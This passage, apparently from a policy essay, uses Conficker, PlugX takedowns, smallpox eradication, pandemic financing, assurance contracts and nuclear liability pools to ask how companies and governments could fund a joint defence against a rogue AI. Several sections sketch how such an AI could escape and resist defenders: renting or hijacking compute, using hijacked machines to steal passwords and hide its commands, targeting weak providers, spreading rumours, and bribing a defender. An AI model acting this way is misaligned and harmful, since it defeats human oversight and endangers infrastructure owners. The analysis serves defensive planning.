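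Providers of similar size had infection counts that differed by a factor of about a hundred, and often by a factor of ten within one country. Some of this gap may be measurement error, since providers that block a common route for outgoing mail can appear to have fewer infected machines than they do. But a gap that large suggests that managers can choose how much to do. Larger providers had slightly fewer infected machines per customer than small ones, possibly because they had automated more of the work.

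Providers often did very little. One with over four million customers told van Eeten and a colleague that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If 1 to 5 per cent of its customers had infected machines, as van Eeten and colleagues assume, 40,000 to 200,000 customers were affected. Contacting a customer costs the provider money, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks. Blacklisting gives providers some reason to act. When a provider sends too much spam, other networks refuse its mail. Its own customers then complain, and answering them is expensive.

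Several governments and industries tried to change this with national anti-botnet schemes. Germany's, for example, identified infected machines, told their owners through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues compared the countries with the leading schemes to the rest and found no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared (*p* = 0.54, so a difference this large would often arise by chance). Because only a handful of countries had such schemes, the test could have missed a modest benefit, though a large one should have been easier to see.

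German and Dutch participants said that their schemes had passed the Conficker data on to providers. The providers may have ignored it because the worm no longer had a controller. Ignoring it was probably a mistake, because a machine with one infection is open to others. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6 per cent when Asghari and colleagues matched them day by day. Two North American providers that did contact their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others soon caught the worm again.

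The two studies are reasonably consistent. Providers can make a difference, but giving them information and a helpline doesn't oblige them to use either. Van Eeten and colleagues found only limited evidence that government policy helped. Countries in an international anti-spam agreement had 12 per cent fewer infections on average, but the effect changed direction in one of the fuller statistical models.

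### What a court order adds

In 2009 Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who later led the group fighting the Conficker worm, complained that laws against running programs on other people's computers also stopped defenders from releasing a program to disable the worm. A court can remove that obstacle.

In April 2011, a US court let the government replace the servers that controlled a botnet called Coreflood and order the infected computers to stop running its malware. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the new servers had to keep repeating the order. The FBI asked owners for written consent before deleting the malware from their computers.

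PlugX is a program that, according to the US Justice Department, hackers working for the Chinese government used to spy on people. French police and the security company Sekoia found a way to make one version of it delete itself. The FBI then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and sent the delete command to infected computers in the United States without asking their owners. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the operation had cleaned about 4,200 computers and networks. The FBI told the owners through their internet providers.

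This solves the problem that defeated the Conficker group, because it works even if the owner never reads a message. Taxpayers pay for it, and the defenders don't risk prosecution for cleaning other people's machines. But the FBI cleaned thousands of machines over several months, whereas Conficker was on millions. The FBI's warrants covered only the United States, so other countries had to authorise their own operations. The method also depended on a self-delete command built into PlugX by its makers. A rogue AI is unlikely to come with one that still works, and a program that removes it without one could damage the owner's files.

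### What a cloud provider stands to lose

A rogue AI might rent computing power instead of hijacking it. The cloud provider then owns the machine and can switch it off without persuading anyone else, which avoids much of the difficulty of shutting down a botnet. But the provider earns money from the AI as long as the account stays open.

Suppose a provider thinks there is a probability *q* that a suspicious account belongs to a rogue AI. Closing the account loses a profit of *m*, and if the customer is innocent, the provider also pays *d* in damages. Leaving a rogue AI running costs the provider *s*. It closes the account if

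*qs* > *m* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

With invented values of $100,000 for *m*, $400,000 for *d* and $1 million for *s*, the provider acts when *q* is above 36 per cent. If the AI would also do $100 million of harm to others, closing the account would be best for everyone taken together once *q* passed about 0.5 per cent. Making the provider liable for even a tenth of that harm would lower the provider's threshold to about 4 per cent.

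Reducing the cost of mistakes also lowers the threshold. If the provider could pause the account for a few hours while it checked who the customer was, at a cost of $20,000, it would do so whenever *q* was above about 2 per cent. The Conficker group benefited from being able to undo its mistakes. It wrongly shut down a few legitimate websites, but it gave them back promptly and the complaints caused it no serious trouble. A pause could still be dangerous for a hospital that runs its records on rented servers, so a provider would need to know which customers can't safely wait. Standing authority to cut off services in an emergency, with protection for honest mistakes, would also reduce *d*.

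Checking customers before they rent computing power avoids some of these choices, but honest customers dislike delays and paperwork, and a provider that asks fewer questions can win their business. The checks mostly protect other people, as it does when an internet provider cleans up its network. Someone who rents out a few spare processors through an online marketplace has even less reason to check, and may know nothing about the customer except that the payment arrived.

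Some companies go further and sell "bulletproof" hosting, which keeps criminals' servers online despite complaints. Van Eeten and colleagues warn that the concentration they found among internet providers doesn't solve this problem, because criminals need only one willing host. If that host is in a country that won't enforce foreign court orders, the remaining options are to refuse its traffic and payments or to stop selling it equipment. Refusing its traffic also cuts off its innocent customers, and a copy of the AI could keep running there, though earning money or spreading would be harder.

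The Conficker case suggests that defenders shouldn't decide too early which countries will refuse. China helped sooner than the group expected. Some of the countries that couldn't help had legal objections they could have settled before an emergency.

### How a rogue AI would differ from a worm

Conficker's author took weeks to respond to each of the defenders' moves, and then gave up. A capable AI might respond within hours and keep trying. The 37 per cent annual decline that Asghari and colleagues measured therefore probably overstates how fast people would clean up a rogue AI, because Conficker's author had stopped responding by then.

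Conficker also depended on instructions from its author, so the group could make millions of infected machines fairly harmless without accessing them. A rogue AI makes its own decisions. Cutting its copies off from one another would make them less effective, but each could still act alone, so defenders would have to clean the infected machines, which the Conficker group failed to do.

Unlike the Conficker worm, which could run on almost any Windows computer, a large AI model needs far more memory than a home computer has. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would need a terabyte of memory for the parameters alone. That is about 60 times as much as a home computer with 16 gigabytes has, and it would fill at least 12 specialised AI chips with 80 gigabytes each and part of a 13th. Spreading the model over hundreds of home computers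 is possible in principle, but it would be slow because they would have to pass data to one another over ordinary internet connections.

Machines suitable for running a rogue AI are expensive and have far fewer owners than home computers do. Those owners also have a better reason to look for intruders. A worm that uses 1 per cent of a laptop's computing power barely affects its owner, but an AI that takes over a rack of chips uses capacity that the owner could have sold or needed for its own work. Because the owner is harmed by the theft and can stop it, free-riding should be less of a problem when a rogue AI steals large amounts of computing power than when it pays for it.

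This advantage shrinks if a smaller model is capable enough to be dangerous, or if many organisations own the right hardware. Hugging Face, for example, was able to run a strong model on its own machines when it investigated the July break-in. A rogue AI could also keep its main model in a few data centres and use simple programs on millions of hijacked computers to send messages, steal passwords and hide where its orders came from. Defenders could then disable most of the network by finding the data centres, much as the Conficker group did by blocking addresses. However, the next copy of the AI that found a place to run could still take control of the hijacked computers.

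## What pandemics show about joint defence

The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm had no shared budget and little help from governments. Countries facing an epidemic can draw on taxes, laws and the World Health Organization (WHO). They have still run short of money for joint campaigns, penalised one another for giving warnings and kept scarce vaccines at home. But they eradicated smallpox, which is the best evidence that defenders can supply a weakest-link good worldwide.

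### Who paid to end smallpox

In the mid-1960s, smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed 1.5 to 2 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. WHO's members agreed in 1959 to eradicate the disease, but in the early 1960s WHO spent only about $0.5 million a year on the effort. A better-funded campaign began in 1967, and the last outbreak outside a laboratory ended in Somalia in 1977.

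In *Control and Eradication*, Miller, Barrett and Henderson call eradication a weakest-link good and contrast it with control, which suppresses a disease only while someone keeps paying for it. Once smallpox was eradicated, every country could stop vaccinating against it. The table gives the paper's figures for costs and savings, in millions of dollars.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spent by international donors, 1967–79 | 98 |
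| Spent by the countries where smallpox still spread | 200 |
| Saved each year by all developing countries | 1,070 |
| of which India | 722 |
| Saved each year by all industrial countries | 350 |
| of which the United States | 150 |

The savings are rough estimates, because they scale up figures for India and the United States to cover the rest of the world, and another study put India's saving at only $150 million. Miller and colleagues give a ratio of benefits to total costs of 159 to 1, which matches savings that continue for ever, discounted at 3 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the ratio would still be 48 to 1.

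The United States had no smallpox by then, but it was still vaccinating millions of people a year to keep the disease out, and nine of them died of complications in 1968. On these figures, it could have paid the whole $298 million itself and recovered the money in two years. The Center for Global Development reports that the United States was the largest donor and recoups its contribution every 26 days.

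Despite these returns, the smallpox campaign was short of money almost throughout, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history. In July 1975, its staff estimated that they would need about $5 million over three years on top of WHO's regular budget, and they could count on only $2.1 million. The missing $2.9 million was about what the United States would save in a week once vaccination stopped. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, the campaign's leader, D. A. Henderson, warned that the money for Ethiopia would run out in April or May. WHO itself had cut its smallpox allocations by 29 per cent while asking governments for special donations.

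Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that theory suggests neither eradication nor the aid it required should have been vulnerable to free-riding, yet he concludes that the campaign "very nearly failed". Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises two of his explanations: each rich country expected another to pay, and no strong lobby pressed governments for the money. The first is the volunteer's dilemma again, because the United States gained enough from eradication to justify paying alone but gained even more if another country paid.

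### Why the last countries needed outside money

By September 1973, smallpox remained endemic in only five countries: Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Ethiopia had the mild form of the disease, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* explains that famine was a much bigger problem there. India had wanted to eradicate smallpox since 1959, but it lacked the organisation and had other emergencies to pay for.

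Miller and colleagues point out that the last country to eliminate a disease gets only a fraction of the world's gain. Suppose that eliminating smallpox would cost that country $10 million, save it $4 million and save everyone else $1 billion. It would rather spend its money on food, even if every other country had already eliminated the disease. Promises from the others wouldn't change that, but a grant of slightly more than $6 million would. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows that coordination isn't always enough, even when the world as a whole would gain, and that eradication will usually require strong international institutions.

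Fairly small sums could make a large difference if the smallpox campaign was free to spend them as it liked. In western and central Africa, governments paid their own staff and the United States supplied almost everything else, but neither covered petrol or vehicle repairs. WHO paid for those out of its regular budget so the teams could set out. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson's claim that most of the affected countries spent little more than they already did on smallpox control. He had an interest in presenting his campaign as cheap, but its total cost was low enough to make the claim believable. Defenders against a rogue AI may likewise find that a weak cloud provider already has engineers who could do the work, and lacks only someone to direct them and pay for a few things that nobody's budget covers.

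Money can't always secure cooperation. A single government can set back a joint effort because it distrusts the people offering help, even if it gains nothing by refusing. In 2004, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a polio vaccination drive because they believed the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. By then, the world had spent 16 years and more than $3 billion trying to eradicate polio. The disease spread from Nigeria to nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run extra vaccination programmes in areas with more than 300 million people. WHO eventually persuaded Kano's leaders to rejoin.

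### The price of reporting an outbreak

Health workers can contain an outbreak only if they know about it. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, a government must assess urgent events within 48 hours. If an event might become an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within another 24 hours. Governments agreed to these rules in 2005, two years after China concealed the early spread of SARS. A country that restricts travel more tightly than WHO recommends must explain its reasons, but the treaty imposes no fines, either for such restrictions or for hiding an outbreak.

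On 24 November 2021, South Africa followed the rules and told WHO that its scientists had identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later called Omicron. Britain announced the next day that it would ban flights from six southern African countries. More than 50 countries had introduced travel restrictions by 28 November, although WHO advised against blanket bans. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries until 31 December. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans were like a punishment for being good at detecting variants. They also came too late to keep Omicron out of Europe, since Dutch authorities later found it in a sample taken on 19 November.

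A travel ban can make sense for the government imposing it, which may gain a few days to prepare while much of the cost falls abroad. But if bans are frequent, other countries may learn to keep quiet about outbreaks. Suppose an early warning saves other countries $10 billion, and travel bans save them another $1 billion. If the bans raise the chance that the next country stays silent from zero to more than about 9 per cent, the countries imposing them lose more in missed warnings than they gain from the bans.

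Nobody knows how large the effect is, because outbreaks that countries successfully hide go unrecorded. South Africa reported its variant even though it could have expected travel bans, but it had little chance of keeping the variant secret, since laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found it. A government with fewer laboratories could avoid bans by not looking very hard for new variants, much as AI companies can avoid reporting incidents that they never discover.

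Amendments to the regulations came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. They create a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and aim to give poorer countries better access to medicines and finance. They don't promise compensation to a country that loses trade or tourism because it reported an outbreak.

An Ebola epidemic tested the new rules within a year. On 17 May 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency, though not a pandemic emergency, according to allAfrica's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026). By the end of the month, Congo had 906 suspected cases and other countries had imposed travel bans or closed their borders. Tedros asked them to reconsider because such measures "discourage transparency and trust",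 as Ada Derana's *WHO urges countries to reconsider travel restrictions amid Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported. The lack of an approved vaccine against this strain made the bans more understandable, but the two countries still suffered for being open about the outbreak.

### COVID-19 vaccines: fast to invent, slow to share

A vaccine that works can in principle protect people everywhere, so developing one is a best-shot task. Scientists in China published the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December that year. The mumps vaccine, one of the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years.

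Governments paid for much of this speed. The United States put more than $10 billion into Operation Warp Speed, which backed several vaccines at once because nobody knew which would succeed. Germany awarded BioNTech up to €375 million and invested €300 million in CureVac, whose first COVID-19 vaccine was not effective enough to use.

The recipe for a vaccine is a public good once a company is willing to share it, but a dose is not, because it protects only the person who receives it. When doses were scarce, governments looked after their own citizens. From January 2021, the European Union required companies to get permission before exporting vaccines, and in March Italy used this rule to stop 250,000 doses from going to Australia. Few applications were refused, and the EU exported more than a billion doses that year. India's restrictions did much more damage. India had the world's largest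 vaccine manufacturer, but it stopped most exports from spring until autumn because of a severe wave of infections.

COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines and distribute them fairly, relied heavily on doses from India. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached 1 billion only on 15 January 2022. When it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date, it had delivered nearly 2 billion. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than seven in ten in high-income countries.

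A tool that disables a rogue AI would need no factory, but its owner might keep it secret so that the AI couldn't study it. Using the tool would also take experts and chips, and a government whose own power grid was under attack would probably keep those at home, as India kept its vaccines, even if they could do more good elsewhere.

### A trigger that paid too late

After the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to send money to poor countries early in an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest, paid mostly by donor governments, and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. An observable condition that is agreed beforehand and obliges someone to act is called a trigger.

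The table shows the conditions for the full coronavirus payment and when COVID-19 met them. Only deaths in countries eligible for the Bank's help counted, but China was eligible.

| Condition | Met |
|---|---|
| 2,500 deaths | Late February 2020 |
| At least 20 deaths in a second country | Late February 2020 |
| 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak | Late March 2020 |
| Cases still growing fast enough | Confirmed in mid-April 2020 |

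WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The Bank allocated the facility's $195.84 million payout to 64 countries at the end of April, an average of about $3 million each. By then, COVID-19 had killed more than 200,000 people worldwide.

An earlier Ebola outbreak killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020. The bonds paid nothing because their conditions also required deaths in other countries, and neighbouring countries had almost none. A separate cash fund within the facility did send some help.

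The strict conditions kept down the interest that donors had to pay, and an independent company checked them, so investors couldn't easily dispute the result. But the designers chose to measure harm that had already happened. The 12-week wait gave investors some protection against paying for a brief outbreak, and it delayed money for poor countries during the early weeks when it would have done the most good. The Bank later dropped its plans for a second set of bonds. During a 12-week wait, a rogue AI's copies would multiply about 4,000-fold even if they doubled only once a week.

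### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments tried to cover both warnings and vaccines in one agreement. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Reporting an outbreak would then bring a country some benefit as well as harm.

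*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, describes the main terms. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the relevant products as it made them. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices. The annex does not yet define who counts as a participating manufacturer.

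Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement by May 2026, but WHO's members gave them another year. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the members again promise to finish by May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they plan three more rounds, in January, February and March. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States, which paid more than any other donor to end smallpox, left WHO in January 2026.

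The central dispute is over whether researchers and companies should be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Richer countries want this, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries fear that they would then hand over their data without any guarantee of vaccines, since nobody could tell which company had used it. A binding contract with each user would solve that problem, but it could slow down research in an emergency.

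*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. A few delegations told the network that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Tedros disagrees and told delegates in November, "The deadline is the next pandemic". Both sides have a point. A vague text could leave poorer countries as badly off as they were in 2021, but the talks have already lasted longer than it took to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, and the next outbreak may come before they finish.

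AI companies could face a similar dispute if they had to share records of a rogue AI's behaviour. A small firm that handed over its logs would want assurance that the large laboratories would share any countermeasure they built from those logs.

### Is a rogue AI like a disease?

The smallpox campaign had time to recover from setbacks. People who caught the disease took up to 17 days to become infectious, so health workers could often find and vaccinate their contacts first. Refugees brought smallpox back to Bangladesh in 1972, but the campaign still succeeded there three years later. A rogue AI that spread within hours would leave much less time to recover from a setback like this, or for a funding appeal that took months.

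Unlike a virus, a rogue AI could also choose its targets. Smallpox lasted longest where war, poverty or distance made health workers' jobs hardest, but it didn't seek out those places. A rogue AI could look for the cloud provider with the worst security or the government that trusted its neighbours least. It could also spread the kind of rumour that stopped polio vaccination in Kano.

A rogue AI would also be harder to detect than smallpox, which gave almost everyone who had it an obvious rash and was not carried by animals. Even so, WHO staff searched for two years after the last known case before declaring smallpox eradicated. Polio is a better guide to an AI that hides, because many people carry the virus without symptoms. In Sudan, one type of poliovirus circulated for more than three years while the country's monitoring appeared to be working well.

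Perhaps the largest difference is that defenders would have to keep paying for protection after removing a rogue AI. Nobody is likely to invent smallpox again by accident, but a company could lose control of a new AI the following year. In Miller and colleagues' terms, defenders would be controlling the threat rather than eradicating it. They would get nothing like the permanent savings that repaid the United States every 26 days, and even those savings didn't persuade governments to fund the smallpox campaign properly. Defenders could reuse much of what they had built, but they would have to keep staffing and updating it.

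In other ways, defenders against a rogue AI would have an easier task. The smallpox campaign needed tens of thousands of health workers in dozens of countries, some of which were fighting civil wars. Only a few companies own the most capable AI systems, so their managers could all join one call and agree on a warning system or a shared laboratory far more quickly than WHO's members can agree on an annex. These companies also have plenty of money, so none would need a grant to cover basic costs.

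The small number of defenders helps less once the AI has moved onto other people's machines, because the defenders then include every cloud provider and every company with suitable chips. Having few defenders also makes each large company's cooperation more important. If one of five leading developers refused to share what it knew, the others might lose a fifth of the available expertise, and perhaps the only people who understood the AI.

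No one made a living from smallpox, either. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support the campaign to eradicate it during the Cold War because doing so gave neither an advantage over the other. The Soviet Union could donate large quantities of vaccine without revealing anything about its weapons. By contrast, an AI company that lends its best model to a joint defence, or explains how its own system escaped, may help a competitor build its next model.

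## Paying for defence in advance

The smallpox campaign spent years asking for money while each rich country waited for another to give it. To avoid a similar delay, defenders against a rogue AI could settle who pays before an incident begins. Each could pledge to contribute if the others do, or governments could require them all to contribute.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others pledge too. Suppose ten defenders could buy a shared defence that costs 60 and is worth 10 to each of them. Each is asked to pledge 6, and nobody pays unless all ten pledge. A defender that pledges gains 4 if the other nine do the same, and loses nothing if they don't. A defender that refuses gains nothing either way, because its refusal cancels the defence, so it never does worse by pledging.

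*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. Some people stay away because they fear that too few others will come and their work will be wasted. The mayor can reassure them by promising to start only if enough workers turn up. Others stay away because they expect to get the dike without helping. To bring them in, the mayor has to announce that nobody will build anything unless the whole town agrees to help.

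Requiring unanimity makes agreement harder, because it gives every party a veto. If ten defenders each have a 95 per cent chance of pledging, independently of one another, the chance that all ten pledge is only about 60 per cent. Tabarrok adds that doubts can be self-fulfilling. If pledging takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, a person who expects somebody else to refuse will stay at home.

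A defender with a veto could also refuse to sign until the other nine paid its share. They would do better to give in, since each would pay 6.67 for a defence worth 10 to it. A rogue AI could block the contract by paying a single defender slightly more than 4 to refuse.

Suppose instead that eight pledges of 7.5 are enough. One refusal need no longer stop the defence, but each defender would now rather be one of the two that don't pay, since those two gain 10 each and the other eight gain only 2.5. If exactly eight pledge, none of them wants to drop out, because that would cancel the defence. But the defenders still have to settle which eight will pledge. If all ten pledge with the same probability, as in the volunteer's dilemma, the equilibrium probability is 54 per cent, and the defence gets enough pledges only 9 per cent of the time. Defenders who could talk to one another would do much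 better, perhaps by drawing lots. But once they had named the eight, any one of them could stop the defence by refusing, unless somebody else had agreed to step in.

Treaties often contain a similar condition, called a minimum-participation clause. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. Several, including the United States, China and India, haven't, so the treaty has never come into force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a looser clause, which required ratification by 55 countries, including enough developed ones to account for 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russian entry to the World Trade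 Organization.

An agreement among AI defenders could take effect once its signatories control a set share of computing power, rather than once a set number have signed. If the threshold were 80 per cent of the relevant chips, only a company with more than a fifth of them could block the agreement alone.

### Paying pledgers if the target is missed

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract gives people a reason to pledge even when they expect others to refuse. The organiser promises to pay those who pledge if too few people do. Suppose a government promises each of the ten defenders a payment of 1 if that defender pledges and the contract fails. The table shows a defender's payoffs under this offer.

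| | The other nine all pledge | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Pledging is now better whatever the others do, so all ten should pledge, and the government then pays nothing. But the government has to keep its offer small. If it offered each pledger 5, nine pledgers would collect 45 when the tenth refused, more than the 40 that all ten would gain from the defence, so the group could arrange for one member to refuse and then split the money.

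When only eight pledges are necessary, the payment doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride, because a defender that expects eight others to pledge still gains more by refusing. But it does keep failure from being a stable outcome, because any defender that expected the contract to fail would pledge to collect the payment.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which dominant assurance contracts increased the supply of public goods. The contracts work less well when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and a profit-maximising organiser offers a contract that succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that this uncertainty will usually prevent the contracts from raising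 large sums, though AI systems that could predict one another's preferences might do better.

Defenders against a rogue AI would face a lot of this uncertainty, because the organiser couldn't tell beforehand how likely each company thinks an escape is. A company that thinks an escape very unlikely would turn down a contract that a more worried company would sign.

### Levies and the nuclear industry's pool

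A government can avoid the veto by making contributions compulsory. For example, it might tax large owners of AI chips and spend the money on a monitoring centre. A levy could also impose the proportional split that smaller defenders would reject if contributions were voluntary. The money would arrive before an incident, in time to pay for staff and equipment. But a flat levy gives a company no new reason to be careful or to watch its rivals, and a government can't easily tax companies abroad.

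American nuclear power companies pay into a different kind of scheme, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. Together with the plant's own insurance, they would provide about $15.5 billion, and a possible 5 per cent surcharge would raise the total to $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

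An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take over six years. That is too slow to help stop a rogue AI, and even slower than the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Insurers, who already held the money, paid much faster after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, cover was available by the time the state's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

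A rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added after Three Mile Island is a better model for funding a defence. It requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to make a damaged reactor safe and decontaminate the site. A government could similarly make an AI developer insure the cost of tracking down and removing its own system if it escaped. The insurer would need to pay within hours, before anyone had settled who was at fault.

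Retrospective premiums give each reactor owner only a small stake in policing the others. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole pool, the owner of one reactor faces an expected charge of $158,000 a year. Inspections that halved the risk would save that owner $79,000 a year and all the owners together about $7.5 million. Policing is therefore a public good among the owners, and each would rather leave it to the others.

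The owners eventually acted together in 1979, after Three Mile Island, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Congress had made them liable for one another's accidents four years before that, so fear of another accident and of tighter regulation probably did more to bring them together than the retrospective premiums did. No accident has required those premiums.

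Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service call the Act an unjustified subsidy, because it limits what the industry pays for its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while a similar American accident involving three reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money and may get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

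### Making AI companies pay for one another's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. If one of them caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. The riskiest companies would pay the most, under a formula that might include their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. A developer with a good safety record could therefore owe less than a careless one, which is not the case for reactor owners.

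Suppose a developer worth $200 billion does $500 billion of damage. It pays all it has, and four other developers owe the remaining $300 billion. If their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, they pay $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion. Sums like these give a company a far stronger reason to worry about its rivals than $158 million does.

Friedman expects the companies to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and perhaps setting up a joint insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done. He suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from competition law. Such cooperation is plausible among so few companies, but each would still be tempted to free-ride. If a $1 billion inspection programme lowered the chance of the disaster by one percentage point, it would save the four companies an expected $3 billion. The company with the 40 per cent share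 would save $1.2 billion and might pay for the inspections by itself. If all four had equal shares, each would save only $0.75 billion, and none would pay without an agreement to split the cost.

Tying shares to risk rewards careful companies with a smaller share of other companies' damages, but it also gives them less reason to inspect their rivals. The riskiest company would have the strongest incentive to inspect, though it may be the least suited to doing so.

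The scheme could make a company more careless if it expected rivals to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the company responsible has run out of money. He acknowledges that bankruptcy could be harmful if that company were unusually able to prevent further damage. This concern is serious with a rogue AI, because its developer would probably know the most about how to stop it. Alternatives include making the others pay once costs reach a fixed sum, letting a public authority decide when they pay, or treating their payments as loans that the company responsible must repay.

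The scheme's main attraction for the common defence is that a rival's escaped AI becomes every developer's financial problem. A developer that might owe $60 billion has good reason to lend engineers and servers to a competitor. But Friedman notes that the scheme is less effective if courts rarely find companies liable. The other developers would therefore share the culprit's interest in preventing anyone from proving whose AI it was. They might help stop the damage but keep quiet about the evidence, so investigators would need their own access to it.

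Lawmakers could also extend liability to a company's business partners. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would let US states impose joint and several liability across the AI value chain. A victim could then generally recover the whole loss from any one of the liable companies, so businesses that put a developer's model into their own products would have more reason to ask how safe it was.

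### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But insured companies have less to lose from an accident, so they may take more risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs these two effects. Insurers have spread good safety practices and paid for research in some industries, while in others they have underpriced their policies to win customers, or even helped customers hide information.

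Trout thinks insurance could do a lot to make AI developers safer, but only if governments require it. He prefers a rule that covers only catastrophes and leads a few major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The rule would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research.

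A mutual could solve the inspection problem in the four-company example. It would receive the full $3 billion benefit of a $1 billion inspection programme on its members' behalf, so no member would have to pay for it alone. However, an insurer has little reason to prevent damage beyond the amount it has promised to cover, and members that own their inspector may prefer it to be lenient. Weil and Arnold (2025) add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

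The table compares the compulsory schemes.

| Scheme | What a company pays | When | Who gains by watching careless companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat levy | An amount set by law | Before an incident | Nobody, beyond those who already did |
| Nuclear site insurance | About $1.5 million a year per site on average | Before | The insurers, which cover up to $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | An equal share, up to about $158 million per reactor | After, over several years | Reactor owners, but only slightly |
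| Friedman's shared liability | A share based on its riskiness | After, usually once the culprit's money runs out | Other developers, especially those with large shares |
| Trout's mutual insurer | A premium, which can depend on its risk | Before | The mutual, up to the amount it covers |

### What companies offer now

None of these compulsory schemes yet applies to AI developers, which decide for themselves what to contribute. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others published an open letter (OpenAI, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*), which had 116 signatories according to OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’*. They called on governments to fund defences for essential services, and on leading AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and access to their models. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*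 pointed out that the letter gave no amounts.

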